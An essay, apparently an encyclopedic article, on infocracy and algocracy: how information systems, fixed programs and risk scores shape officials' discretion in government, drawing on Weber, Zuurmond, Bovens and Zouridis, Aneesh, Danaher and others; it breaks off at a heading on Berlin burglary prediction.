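# Algocracy and infocracy: government through algorithms and information systems

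## Bureaucracy, official discretion and automated decisions

Infocracy and algocracy are names for government in which software shapes officials' decisions more than written rules or personal judgment do. The software may only store a file and bring up the next form, or it may produce the decision and print the letter. Most of the ideas behind the two terms come up in an ordinary decision about whether to pay someone a benefit.

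Suppose a man has lost his job and applies for income support. By law, applicants qualify if they earn less than 1,000 euros a month, have less than 6,000 euros in savings and are "available for work". He meets the income and savings conditions, but he looks after his sick mother three days a week, and the law does not define availability.

In one town a caseworker reads a man's file, looks up the guidance, asks a colleague, and concludes that two free weekdays are enough. She writes down her reason and signs. If she had refused him, he could have appealed to her superior and then to a court.

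In the next town, a program decides the application and nobody reads the file. The applicant fills in an online form, and the program checks three conditions that its designers wrote: income below 1,000, savings below 6,000, and at least 20 hours a week free for work. He enters 16 hours and receives a letter of refusal.

In the capital, caseworkers still handle claims, but they see a risk score for each claimant. The man's score is 82 out of 100, which a statistical model computed from the records of earlier claimants. A high score means that his claim resembles claims that later turned out to be wrong or fraudulent. The caseworker can pay him or pass his file to investigators. She does not know why his score is 82 and not 30, and quite possibly nobody else in the building does either.

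### Weber's bureaucracy

A caseworker who follows a rulebook works in a bureaucracy as the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) defined it. In Weber's *Economy and Society*, which his widow published, each office has a fixed area of competence, so a benefits official may rule on benefits but not on taxes. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and a citizen can appeal from the lower to the higher. Officials work from written documents, "the files", which the office keeps. They are trained, work full time and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. *Digital Weberianism* (Muellerleile and Robertson, 2018) condenses Weber's list to specialised offices, codified procedures under a hierarchy, and the management of information through files. It argues that digital systems continue this form of organisation, with data moving around the office where paper used to.

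Weber thought that bureaucracy had spread because it was technically better than its rivals, much as machine production is better than work by hand. Officials follow calculable rules "without regard for persons", so the same facts should lead to the same result, whoever the applicant and the official are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber*, he believed that predictable institutions help people find their way around and pursue their own ends, but also reduce them to cogs. Weber also mentions a picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops out a verdict, with reasons, at the bottom. He remarks that people angrily rejected this picture, perhaps because a thorough bureaucratisation of justice would come rather close to it. The program with the 20-hour condition is closer to that automaton than a bureaucratised court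 would be.

Weber's list is an ideal type, a deliberately pure and one-sided model of an institution against which researchers compare real cases. "Ideal" here does not imply approval. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, complain that many later writers took the model for a description or a recommendation. A benefits office that loses files and favours officials' relatives does not refute Weber, because researchers use the model to see how far, and in which direction, a real office departs from it. Newer terms such as "infocracy" need the same care, since an agency can resemble an infocracy in some respects and not in others.

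### Discretion

The phrase "available for work" left the caseworker with a choice. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose how a rule applies to a case. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, cites K. C. Davis's much-used definition, which says that an officer has discretion wherever the *effective* limits on his power leave him free to choose between courses of action, including doing nothing. Since only effective limits count, a caseworker may have discretion because the legislature gave it to her or simply because nobody checks her decisions. Hupe therefore separates the discretion that a rule-maker grants from the way officials use it, which can vary a good deal under the same law.

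Michael Lipsky, whose 1980 book on "street-level bureaucracy" started this line of research, believed that the habits and shortcuts of police officers, teachers and welfare workers effectively become the public policy they are supposed to carry out. He also thought nobody could remove discretion from welfare work altogether.

Over some thirty years, the Dutch student grants office removed nearly all of its officials' discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials once decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much he should get. This discretion allowed both kindness and prejudice. Some officials telephoned students to ask how they were doing. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education, and a girl might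 receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less discretion at each stage. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new statute set out the assessment in minute detail. Clerks now typed in the forms, the computer produced the decisions, and a person looked at an application only if the student lodged an objection.

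Automation brought clear gains. Decisions no longer depended on an official seeing the car from a window. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems, programs that apply coded legal rules, fully supported them. Discretion remained, but on their account it moved to the system designers and legal staff who turn a statute into code and must settle what its vague terms mean. Someone had to choose the figure of 20 hours, for example. In the Dutch system, the designers coded the rules on travel expenses according to one reading of the law, which the administrative court rejected.

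When a system decides cases automatically, a designer who misreads the law harms every applicant of that kind in the same way, whereas a caseworker who misreads it harms the people whose cases she handles. A single correction to the system can then put all later cases right. How much of a law designers can code depends on how the legislature wrote it. Bovens and Zouridis point out that provisions in if/then form translate easily into algorithms, but a law that only lists interests for an official to weigh does not.

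### Rules that people write and rules that a model learns

The fixed program fits on one line: pay if income is below 1,000, savings are below 6,000 and free hours are at least 20. Anyone with the code can trace the man's refusal to the 16 hours he entered, then argue that 20 is the wrong threshold. Programs like this are still part of the study of algocracy. Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019) note in *Algorithmic governance* that some of the algorithms in use work on small amounts of data and do not learn.

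Developers produce the risk score differently. They collect the records of, say, 100,000 past claims. Each record has several fields (age, income, changes of address) and a label showing whether investigators later found something wrong. The developers choose a formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the formula's results match the labels as closely as possible. They then enter the new claimant's fields into the formula, which gives a score of 82. People chose the data, the label and the type of formula, but nobody wrote the rule that leads from this man's circumstances to his score.

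A learned rule can still be a readable one. Imagine that training produced this:

score = 10 + 30 (if the claimant moved house in the past year) + 42 (if his income varies from month to month)

The man moved last spring and used to work irregular shifts, so he gets 10 + 30 + 42 = 82. The caseworker can see these grounds for suspicion and object if she thinks they are poor. But a model might instead use several hundred fields, with the effect of each depending on the values of the others. A change of address could then raise the score of a young man with irregular earnings and lower that of a widow with a pension. A full explanation of a score would be about as long as the model itself, so a short one would leave out most of what produced the score.

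The philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* adopts the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's distinction between interpretable and non-interpretable systems, which fits these two cases. People can explain in human language how an interpretable system works, but a non-interpretable system relies on factors too complex for them to follow. The resulting problem is usually called opacity, meaning that people cannot understand the reasons for a decision even when nobody conceals anything and they can see every number in the model.

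Opacity therefore differs from the older problem of official secrecy. Weber wrote that bureaucracies hide their knowledge from criticism as well as they can. But he also held that behind every bureaucratic act there are, in principle, reasons that one can debate: either the case falls under a norm, or the official has weighed ends against means. A court can order a secretive office to produce the files that record those reasons. With a non-interpretable score, there may be no such reasons to produce. The score also concerns how much a claimant resembles other people whose claims went wrong, while the rulebook and the fixed program both concern whether he is entitled to the money.

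### In, on and out of the loop

How much an official can do about a computer's output is a separate question from how the computer produced it. Danaher describes the official's power over the output using three terms from the debate about military drones, and applies them to a tax authority.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must start or approve each decision. Tax software, for example, selects taxpayers for audit only when an inspector asks it to. With a human *on* the loop, the system runs by itself, and a person may oversee and override it. The software continuously sorts through tax data and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials may decline to act on. With the human *out* of the loop, the system selects the taxpayer and handles the whole case without any official involved.

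Under this scheme, the caseworker who sees the risk score is in the loop, because the claim is not paid until she approves it. With the fixed program, her colleagues are out of the loop, at least until an applicant objects.

The labels describe formal powers, which can mislead about who actually decides. The Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s were in the loop by any definition. They were formally responsible for every application, but according to Bovens and Zouridis they merely pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. Katzenbach and Ulbricht think the simple distinction between in and out of the loop fails when one looks closely at how people and machines work together. Danaher adds that people in or on the loop may struggle to challenge a system they cannot interpret. An agency's assurance that "a human takes the final decision" is therefore of little value unless one knows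 what that human can see and how hard it is for her to disagree.

### Legitimacy and autonomy

Danaher uses "legitimacy" to mean the property a coercive public decision process must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. Weber, as Sager and Rosser explain, used the word to mean people's willingness to obey. Claimants might put up with risk scores for years without complaint, but that would not settle whether the state had any right to sort them in this way. In what follows, the word has Danaher's sense.

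Intellectual autonomy means forming one's beliefs on grounds that one can assess for oneself. A caseworker who suspects a man because two bank statements in his file do not match has it, while a colleague who suspects him because the screen shows a score of 82 has much less. Moral autonomy means deciding for oneself what is right and being able to justify it to others. An official who can tell a man whose rent is due only that his score was high offers him little justification. The idea of moral autonomy owes much to Immanuel Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw freedom as acting on a rational principle that one accepts from within, which is more than choosing as one likes.

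Scholars of public administration use "autonomy" in a different sense from philosophers. Hupe uses it for an actor's freedom to pursue its own course because others trust its expertise. Autonomy in the philosophical sense also differs from discretion. The caseworker in the capital has plenty of discretion, since she may ignore the score whenever she likes, but she has no basis for deciding when she should.

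People complained about what large organisations do to their staff before computers existed. Weber, for example, called the official a small cog in a mechanism that never stops moving. Anyone who objects to government by software in particular has to show that it takes away something that rulebooks and hierarchies had left to officials or citizens.

An infocracy is an organisation that controls its staff mainly through its information systems. An algocracy is a governance system in which computer algorithms structure and constrain what people in it can do and know, and the term is neutral. Two questions are whether these words describe government accurately and whether what they describe is objectionable.

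## Infocracy: control through information systems

"Infocracy" is the English form of the Dutch *infocratie*. Arre Zuurmond (1994) used the word in his doctoral thesis in public administration, *De infocratie*, for a kind of organisation that he thought was replacing bureaucracy. He described the thesis in its subtitle as a theoretical and empirical rethinking of Weber's ideal type for the information age.

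Many writers on management then expected computers to make organisations looser and freer. *The Prospects for Cyberocracy (Revisited)* (Ronfeldt and Varda, 2008) reprints a 1992 essay describing how executives and theorists promoted the end of hierarchy and the rise of flat organisations, while senior managers found that the new systems might let them do without many of their middle managers.

Zuurmond agreed that networks, organised around a process such as handling a claim from start to finish, were replacing the old pyramid of specialised departments. But he thought that staff in these flatter organisations worked under very tight control. He said in an interview about the thesis that all the fine stories about individual freedom and creativity in a network organisation were simply untrue (Business Process Magazine, *Het gevaar bestaat dat systemen ontstaan die Kafka-achtige toestanden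 creëren* ["There is a danger that systems will emerge that create Kafkaesque conditions"], 2002).

### How a form replaces a supervisor

Zuurmond's example comes from the Dutch social services, whose caseworkers had to find out whether clients drove cars in a certain price range. The head of department used to check that they had done so, then initial and stamp their work. Later the agency linked its information system to that of the national vehicle authority. Now the caseworker fills in a field on the screen and the vehicle authority's system returns the result. If the client's car is worth more than 6,000 guilders, the screen shows the caseworker which steps to take next. The head of department no longer has to check anything.

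Information systems exert control in several ways, each of which had a looser version in the paper office. The first is through data fields, since someone has decided which facts about a client the office records and in what form. On paper, a caseworker could note in the margin that a client's car is valuable only because it has a wheelchair lift. A screen with a single box for the registration number has no room for this note, so the next person to open the file will not learn about the lift.

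Designers can also make an entry compulsory, so that the next screen will not open until the caseworker has filled in the box. She then has to ask the question even if she thinks it is pointless or humiliating in a particular case, whereas on a paper form she could leave the line blank and argue about it later.

When the system is linked to another agency's database, a caseworker no longer needs to judge whether a client's answer is true. She used to ask the client whether he owned a car and decide whether to believe him. Now the answer comes from the vehicle register, which makes it harder for clients to lie and for caseworkers to do favours. But another agency keeps the register, so if a client sold his car last week, she may have to treat him as its owner until that agency corrects its records.

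Finally, the designers set the threshold and list the steps that follow from the answer. The caseworker gets the same list whether the car is worth 6,100 guilders or 60,000.

An information system can also measure the staff who use it. *Wiring Weber's Iron Cage?* (Meijer and Homburg, 2003) describes how the Dutch agency for motor vehicle taxes installed an automated telephone system to pass calls to whichever employee was free. The system also recorded how long callers waited and how long each call took, so managers could monitor the work without walking around the office. The agency used these figures to introduce targets for employees.

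Nobody in this arrangement has to give the caseworker an order. She might work in a self-managing team with no supervisor and feel freer than her predecessor did, even though she has less to decide. In the interview, Zuurmond called this the Taylorisation of professionals, after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory work into timed, standardised motions. He thought information systems were doing to professionals what industrialisation had done to craftsmen. He chose the name "infocracy" because organisations reached this high level of control through information technology.

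### How new it was, and how common

Zuurmond started from five features of Weber's bureaucracy: hierarchy, centralisation, standardisation, specialisation and formalisation. The list is from Zuurmond's book, as reported in *Geen woorden, maar data*, Van Hal's (2020) master's thesis on the city of Rotterdam. The car check weakens hierarchy because the head of department no longer initials files. It makes standardisation and formalisation stricter because the caseworker can finish the task only by the standard route.

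This makes it hard to say whether an infocracy is a new type of organisation or a bureaucracy with better equipment. In *Informatiseren en Leren*, Zuurmond's critic van der Meer attributes to him the claim that entirely new forms of control are replacing bureaucracy. In the interview, however, Zuurmond is reported as saying that the control hardly differs from that in a strict hierarchy. The two claims are compatible if the first is about the means of control and the second about its degree. A caseworker in an infocracy may be no less free than one under a strict boss, but she can argue with a boss, who can make an exception, and she can't do the same with an information system.

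Zuurmond worried about what happens when the system is wrong. He had once helped a single mother whose benefit stopped because a software fault caused a miscalculation. He compared the designers of such systems to people who think so highly of their escalators that they see no need for an emergency stop.

He distinguished five phases of development, from separate automated tasks, through integrated processes, to systems that connect whole sectors. In 2002, however, he thought that most Dutch organisations had barely left the first phase. Isolated programs can impose fields and compulsory entries, but the car check also needs a connection between two agencies. Infocracy was therefore more a forecast than a description of Dutch government as a whole. The social services example shows how the mechanism works, but not how common it was.

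### Whether computers have to tighten control

Van der Meer objects that effects like these do not lie in the technology itself, because a system becomes a way of working only when people interpret and use it. Some officials see information technology as a tool they can adapt to any purpose, while others see it as a bulldozer that destroys their profession. He considers the reply that some possibilities must belong to the object, since a gun is better than a rose for shooting people. He grants that real features matter, but says they have no meaning until people give them one.

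This is a fair warning against assuming that computers bring control with them. It applies less to the car check, because a compulsory field stops the caseworker from moving on, however she interprets it. Zuurmond's research group also defined information systems broadly, to include organisational structures and routines as well as hardware. By that definition, a manager's decision to make the field compulsory is part of the system.

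Van der Meer himself gives a reason to expect such systems to be rigid. They are hard to change, so they fix an organisation's assumptions more firmly. Staff go on collecting the facts once judged relevant and processing them in the way once chosen, and the organisation, like a thermostat, reacts to information without questioning its assumptions. But he also says a new system may turn up information that prompts people to question them.

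Meijer and Homburg offer better evidence, because they studied the effects of different technologies in different offices. They distinguish organisational technologies, such as large databases, which individual users can hardly change, from personal ones, such as e-mail, which users can adapt to their needs. The vehicle tax agency's telephone system was organisational, as was the environment ministry's system for handling companies' requests to send hazardous waste to other European Union countries. Ministry staff scanned every document, and the software alerted the official whose turn it was and let managers plan and monitor the work.

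E-mail had the opposite effect. The national aviation agency introduced it in the early 1990s without any rules on using or keeping messages. Internal communication grew strongly, and officials managed their messages as they saw fit. The foreign ministry did set some standards for official e-mail, but its management had no control over the personal e-mail that civil servants also used for business.

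Meijer and Homburg conclude that computers tend to reinforce how an office already works. Offices with large volumes of standard work choose rigid systems and become more bureaucratic, while offices with specialised work choose flexible tools and become less bureaucratic. If they are right, Zuurmond's thesis fits benefits and tax offices much better than it fits diplomats. Software would also not be to blame for all the control in a benefits office, since the office probably chose that software because its work was already standardised. The evidence is modest. They describe only four of fifteen cases, which Meijer had studied for another purpose, and they claim only that this pattern is more likely than its opposite.

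They also give a reason to want some of this control. Formal systems carry information up to managers, ministers and parliament, who can then hold officials to account. Unelected officials, such as caseworkers, who escape the system also escape control by elected politicians, and may have their own idea of the public good.

### Street, screen and system

Zuurmond described how information systems control staff. Bovens and Zouridis described what happens when an agency continues to operate but its caseworkers disappear. They divided this change into three stages.

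In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and decide their cases with a good deal of discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but always at a computer. They enter a client's details into fixed templates, and digital decision trees leave them little to decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles ordinary cases from start to finish. The remaining staff build and maintain the system, answer questions from the public or deal with objections.

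The Dutch student grants office went through all three stages and reached the last after the statute of 1986.

Their other case, traffic fines, shows the end point more starkly. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can listen to her excuse, look at the road and let her off with a warning. When a roadside camera catches her, computers match the number plate to the car's registered keeper and a fine arrives in the post. A driver who was taking someone to hospital can say so only in an appeal.

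Of these stages, the screen-level bureaucracy comes closest to an infocracy. An infocracy must have staff to control, and Zuurmond had the clerk at the screen in mind. A fully automatic fines system has hardly any caseworkers. The software governs drivers directly, and control over officials applies only to the few who still deal with exceptions.

### Who gains discretion

When caseworkers lose discretion, engineers can gain it, as can designers and legal staff. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found that the managers of the traffic fines operation no longer relied on building large new systems. Self-organising teams of engineers kept proposing small applications and links, and managers then decided on them. The engineers' discretion seemed to have grown since 2000.

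Data analysts have joined them. These analysts study clients in bulk, asking for example which kinds of case belong in the risk category or how clients respond to small nudges. Zouridis and colleagues called them "data cowboys" and saw only the first signs of rules to restrain them. An analyst who decided that investigators should look at everyone with a risk score above 80, for example, would put a man with a score of 82 under suspicion without ever having heard of him.

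Lawmakers gain some control and lose some. They can take discretion from caseworkers by writing rules detailed enough to program. But Zouridis and colleagues report that legislators also adapt the law, or harmonise its concepts, to match the algorithms. A concept that one agency defines by the month and another by the year complicates programming, even if parliament had reasons for the difference. Judges also lose some freedom, because detailed rules leave them less to interpret.

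This transfer matters because most controls on official power were designed for caseworkers. Bovens and Zouridis describe how continental European states developed legal principles over the twentieth century, such as proportionality and equal treatment, to constrain street-level officials. Superiors had to sign decisions, and in municipal social services legal staff used to review caseworkers' decisions in advance. Citizens could lodge an objection and then go to an administrative court, in the Netherlands without hiring a lawyer. These controls mostly apply to decisions in individual cases. A designer who sets the threshold for "available for work" at 20 hours makes no decision about any individual, so a court will probably consider her choice only if a refused applicant appeals.

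Caseworkers also keep more discretion than the three stages suggest. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study by Koopmans-van Berlo and de Bruijn, which found that inspectors restricted by information technology acted strategically to protect their freedom. They also report research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that discretion remains at the operational level but is hidden. An official who wants a certain result can enter the facts that will produce it. For example, a caseworker who thinks the man caring for his mother deserves support could enter 20 free hours even though he told her 16.

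Her superiors would then see a regular file. Before automation she might have argued the case with a legal adviser or her head of department. According to Jorna and Wagenaar, technology replaces such contacts with work instructions, reports and management statistics, so the people who write the rules lose touch with those who apply them. This seriously qualifies the arguments of Zuurmond and of Bovens and Zouridis, because where staff still enter the data, a system can control what they record much more easily than whether it is true. Staff lose this loophole only when the data come from another source, as in the car check.

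*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023) denies that discretion can be located in an algorithm. It warns instead that automation changes the relations between the people involved, so that nobody exercises the judgment that the legislature and the public expected. This could happen with the 20-hour rule. The program applies the threshold automatically, and the person who chose 20 may have thought of it as a technical detail. If parliament left "available for work" undefined so that officials would consider each applicant's circumstances, nobody is now doing so.

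### Chains of systems

By the time Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject, agencies had connected their systems to one another. They describe how this works for Dutch child benefit, drawing on van Eck's research. When a child is born, the municipality records the birth in the population register, and the details pass automatically to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. The bank's computer prepares an application, and in a standard case the parents only have to check it.

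The computer decided 77 per cent of these applications in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest, because the system had marked a possible fraud risk or because the family had connections abroad and the data were incomplete. The computer later adjusts the payment when the child turns 6 or 12, and the parents see the decision only if they ask. Another agency's computers then use the outcome to start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. There were just under 2 million claimants.

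Income tax works similarly. Employers' payroll software calculates most of the tax on wages, and the figures go through the employee insurance agency to the tax authority, which fills in the citizen's return. The computer decides about 90 per cent of the 11 million returns each year, and officials handle the remaining 1.1 million or so. Each decision also sets the citizen's official income, which goes into a national database for other agencies to use. For an estimated 3.5 million people who do not have to submit a return, the income figure is entered automatically.

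Here Zuurmond's linked database has become a long series of linked databases. An official who awards a means-tested benefit receives an income figure that an employer's software calculated and the tax authority's computer confirmed. She may have full legal power over the benefit but no practical way to question the figure. If it is wrong, the citizen has to work out which organisation made the mistake, and by then several others may have acted on it.

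Yet Zuurmond came to think that government shares too little data. In 2022 he became the Dutch government's commissioner for information management. The cabinet had created the post after the childcare benefits affair, in which the state ruined families over small mistakes. *Dwars door de orde* (Zuurmond, 2025) traces the affair back to 2007. The tax authority asked parents to estimate their future income and paid them advances on that basis, although reliable income data were available. He argues that using those data would have made the system of advances largely unnecessary. He wants one organisation to create each piece of data and all others to consult it at the source, without keeping copies.

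This need not be a change of mind, even though Zuurmond had earlier used a data link to illustrate the loss of freedom at work. In that example, the car check, the link supplied a fact and the caseworker had to follow the designers' list of steps in acting on it. An agency can provide the link without the steps, giving its staff better information while leaving the decision to them. But Zuurmond still heads a section of the report with the claim that a "virtual fortress" has replaced Weber's iron cage. The trade publication Computable reports that he now wants an organic, network-based form of organisation in place of the hierarchy. His 2002 warning that people in networks can be much less free than they look also applies to that proposal.

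### Other meanings and neighbouring words

Zuurmond's word had reached English by 2000, when it appeared in the title of a book chapter, *Infocracy or Infopolis?*, and Dutch researchers have continued to use it. In her study of Rotterdam, Van Hal made infocracy one of five types of organisation. She found three of the five within the city government, in projects as different as income support and emptying waste containers, so part of a city government may be an infocracy even if the whole is not.

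The term "cyberocracy" is slightly older than "infocracy" and much vaguer. David Ronfeldt, an American political analyst, introduced it in his 1992 essay. He defined it as rule through information and admitted that he could not yet be more precise. He expected control of information to become a dominant source of power, as noble birth had been under aristocracy. In a narrow sense, cyberocracy would be a form of organisation that displaces bureaucracy, which is close to Zuurmond's idea.

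Ronfeldt, however, was mostly interested in who rules. Ronfeldt and Varda reuse his example of the White House, where better communications from the 1960s onwards allowed presidents and their staff to conduct foreign policy themselves, sometimes without the knowledge of the officials formally in charge. The technology gave those at the top more freedom to act, whereas Zuurmond's caseworker had less. Ronfeldt also thought that cyberocracies could be democratic, totalitarian or something in between, so the term does not imply any particular relationship between officials and the computer systems they use.

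The term "infocracy" is Zuurmond's, but the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven made the separate argument that officials who depend on such systems lose their autonomy. In the abstract of *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he uses "epistemic empowerment" to mean the use of computers to improve human reasoning and decisions. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, credits him with the darker idea of "epistemic enslavement".

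Many readers now know "infocracy" from a short book about public debate by Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher who works in Germany. The book appeared in German in 2021 and in English in 2022. Han contrasts the present with the disciplinary society that Michel Foucault described, in which institutions such as prisons and factories confined people and trained them to obey. Under what Han calls the information regime, people feel free and voluntarily post, search and track themselves, which gives companies and campaigns the data to predict and steer them.

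Han thinks this undermines democracy because democratic argument takes time. Citizens have to listen to one another, weigh reasons and sometimes change their minds. Han takes this ideal from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A constant stream of information, each item interesting only while it is new, leaves no time for this. People react instead of reasoning, and they come to treat their opinions as part of their identity, so a counter-argument feels like an attack.

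The main criticism of the book is that Han gives little evidence for most of these claims. He relies far more on other philosophers than on studies of what people read or how they form political opinions. Such studies would matter because people in different countries use similar phones and platforms but have very different politics. His argument also assumes that the public once listened and reasoned better than it does today, which he does not establish.

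Even if Han is right, his infocracy and Zuurmond's can exist separately. A country whose citizens are constantly on their phones could still run its benefits office on paper files, and a caseworker could spend her day filling in compulsory fields even where public debate is healthy.

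## Algocracy: software that sets what people can do

The word "algocracy" joins "algorithm" to the Greek ending for "rule" or "power". The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the idea around 2000 while studying people in India who did online work for American companies. Danaher, who applies the word to government, credits Aneesh with using it earlier.

### Control from another continent

American companies were sending work to India that could be done over a data link, such as writing software, processing insurance claims, bookkeeping and transcription. A manager in New Jersey could not supervise a programmer in Delhi in person, and was not her boss, because she worked for a different company. Yet the practice grew rapidly, and Aneesh wanted to know what coordinated the work.

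His answer, in *Global Labor* (2009), is the design of the work process. Workers on both continents used the same data servers, and the software determined how they did the work. For example, a clerk near Delhi might process claims for an insurer in Ohio. The software would not let her close a claim until she attached an estimate of the damage, so nobody in Ohio would have to tell her to do it.

Aneesh (2002), in *Technologically Coded Authority*, had already distinguished three ways of governing an organisation: through office, surveillance and code. Applying all three to the same task, such as limiting a shop clerk's refunds to 500 euros, shows how they differ.

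Bureaucracy, in Weber's sense, is government by office. For example, a handbook may forbid a clerk to pay large refunds without a superior's signature. This rule works only if she knows it and accepts that it binds her. If she pays out 700 euros without a signature, the customer still gets the money, and an auditor may notice later.

Surveillance influences the clerk because she knows someone may be watching. She could still refund 700 euros, but she would expect to be questioned about it. Aneesh's model is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which guards in a central tower could see into every cell, but prisoners could not tell whether anyone was looking. His modern examples include a factory computer that tests products and logs each result under the technician's name, so that the firm can trace defects to individuals.

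When the limit is written into code, the refund box rejects any number above 500. The clerk cannot exceed the limit even if she has never heard of it or thinks it absurd, and nobody needs to watch or punish her. Aneesh's example is a bank teller who cannot type an address into the field for a telephone number. He writes that such software shapes an environment in which there is no alternative to doing the work as prescribed. He concludes that this kind of authority does not need legitimacy in Weber's sense, meaning people's willingness to obey.

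She can also no longer break a rule for a good reason and defend herself afterwards, as she could under the handbook. But she might get around the software by entering two refunds of 350 euros. Code blocks only the wrong actions its designers thought of, so the claim that she has "no alternative" is more accurate for a single screen than for her whole job.

Aneesh's argument is close to Zuurmond's thesis about Dutch offices, which appeared eight years earlier. Aneesh, too, was arguing against the view that companies with fewer middle managers gave their staff more freedom. He drew on about 50 formal interviews, and as many informal ones, with programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the two countries. He calls the paper primarily theoretical and uses the interviews as illustrations, so it is a better guide to how control by code works than to how widespread it was.

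The 2009 article compares algocracy with bureaucracy and the market. Legal rules govern conduct in a bureaucracy, prices in a market, and programming in an algocracy. Danaher stresses that these systems overlap. In ride-hailing, for example, drivers work for a price, as in any market, but software also assigns their rides and evaluates them. *Algorithmic Management* traces the term in its title to a 2015 study of how companies such as Uber and Lyft manage drivers they do not employ in the traditional way.

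Some scholars doubt that code has produced anything distinct from bureaucracy. Peeters and Schuilenburg (2018), in *Machine justice*, regard the algorithms that police and courts use to assess risk as essentially bureaucratic, and Muellerleile and Robertson also see more continuity than rupture. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Aneesh presents algocracy as an ideal type and says that it has not completely replaced bureaucratic order. The 500-euro limit is the same rule in the handbook and in the software, but the software applies it whether or not the clerk agrees to follow it.

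### Danaher's definition

Aneesh was writing about companies and their workers. In 2016 Danaher applied the term "algocracy" to public decisions and defined it more exactly, as a governance system that computer-programmed algorithms organise and structure. The algorithms collect and order the data on which people typically base decisions, and help to process the data and pass them through the system. This structures and constrains how people in the system interact with one another, the data and the public.

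The benefits office with the risk scores fits each part of this. Software gathers a claimant's earnings and changes of address from several registers, turns them into a score of 82, and places him near the top of a list on a caseworker's screen. She sees the score before she reads anything he wrote. She spends the morning on the claims at the top and passes some to investigators she might otherwise never have contacted. The claimant does not know the score exists, so he cannot dispute it.

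The caseworker can still pay him, though, whereas Aneesh's teller cannot put the address in the wrong field. Danaher's "constrain" is thus weaker than Aneesh's "no alternative", because it covers software that directs people's attention as well as software that blocks their actions. Danaher says that algorithms can constrain people merely by packaging information in a particular way. They can also do so by changing people's physical surroundings, as when a passport gate opens only if a camera matches the traveller's face to the photograph.

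Danaher's definition covers only "computer-programmed" algorithms. An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to an output, so a paper checklist is one too, but Danaher excludes paper because the problem that interests him comes from the growth of data. He does not require full automation. A system can be an algocracy with people in, on or out of the loop, and it can operate inside an existing legal bureaucracy.

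Danaher uses "algocracy" for something that already exists and is more mundane than computers seizing control of government for their own ends, though he says that may be possible one day. He doesn't mean the word as a criticism. "Bureaucracy" and "technocracy" often sound like complaints, but "democracy" has the same ending and usually doesn't. He thinks algocratic systems can have many good qualities.

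Others define the word more narrowly or more broadly. The encyclopedia article *Algocracy* (Vicente 2027) describes a model in which algorithms govern instead of humans. The office with the risk scores would hardly qualify, since people wrote the law, chose the data and sign the decisions. In a talk published by the think tank IEET, Danaher defines algocracy as "rule by algorithm" and applies the term to any use of big data, artificial intelligence or robotics in governance. The 2016 definition is better than either because it specifies what software must do to people for the word to apply.

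The definition is still much wider than Danaher's worry, which concerns data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data. An agency can mine data to describe the past, for example by searching financial records for old frauds, or to predict which offender is most likely to commit another crime. People can tell the software beforehand what pattern to look for or let it find patterns itself. The program that refuses anyone with fewer than 20 free hours a week is part of an algocracy by definition, but it does no data mining, so Danaher's arguments about incomprehensible decisions barely apply to it.

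### Four types of government organisation

In *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021) give the word a narrower meaning. They construct an ideal type in Weber's sense and compare it with three others: the infocracy, the machine bureaucracy and the professional bureaucracy. The last two names come from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who classified organisations by how they coordinate their staff.

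A machine bureaucracy does routine work and standardises how it is done. Every clerk follows the same written steps, so one clerk can finish what another began. A professional bureaucracy does work that varies too much for this, such as surgery or criminal investigation, so it standardises skills instead. Surgeons train for years, and the hospital then relies on their judgment about each patient.

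Lorenz and colleagues hold that an infocracy uses technology to improve the machine bureaucracy, whereas an algocracy automates the professional one. Zuurmond's caseworker, for example, was checking the value of a car, which was routine work even before computers. An algocracy automates work that organisations had left to experts because nobody could write down the steps.

Software enters such work by quantifying uncertainty. An experienced detective may feel that burglars will return to a certain street but be unable to say how likely this is, so a senior officer who has never been there has to trust him or argue with him. If a model gives the street a risk score, she can compare it with other streets, order patrols wherever the score exceeds a threshold, and check afterwards whether anyone went.

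In *The algocracy*, the master's thesis in which he developed the type, Lorenz (2019) describes this as a change in what coordinates the staff. Automated advice replaces trained skill, and work that was never routine becomes standardised. The organisation can then centralise decisions and demand more obedience. Lorenz adds that professionals in an algocracy need more analytical and reflective skills than before, which makes sense because someone has to notice when the advice is poor.

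| Type | Kind of work | What mainly coordinates the staff | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine bureaucracy | Routine | Written rules and fixed procedures | A benefits office with paper files |
| Infocracy | Routine | Procedures built into information systems | The same office with compulsory fields and linked registers |
| Professional bureaucracy | Non-routine | Skills that staff acquire through training | Detectives who decide for themselves where to look |
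| Algocracy | Non-routine | Automated advice from the analysis of data | A police force that plans patrols from risk scores |

This scheme classifies some cases differently from Aneesh's. His standard example of algocracy is the bank teller's form, but the table would class it as infocracy because the teller does routine work under the control of an information system. Danaher's definition covers both the second and fourth rows. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about an agency and still disagree about whether it is an algocracy. Here, "algocracy" has Danaher's wide sense except in discussions of Lorenz and colleagues.

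### Predicting burglaries in Berlin

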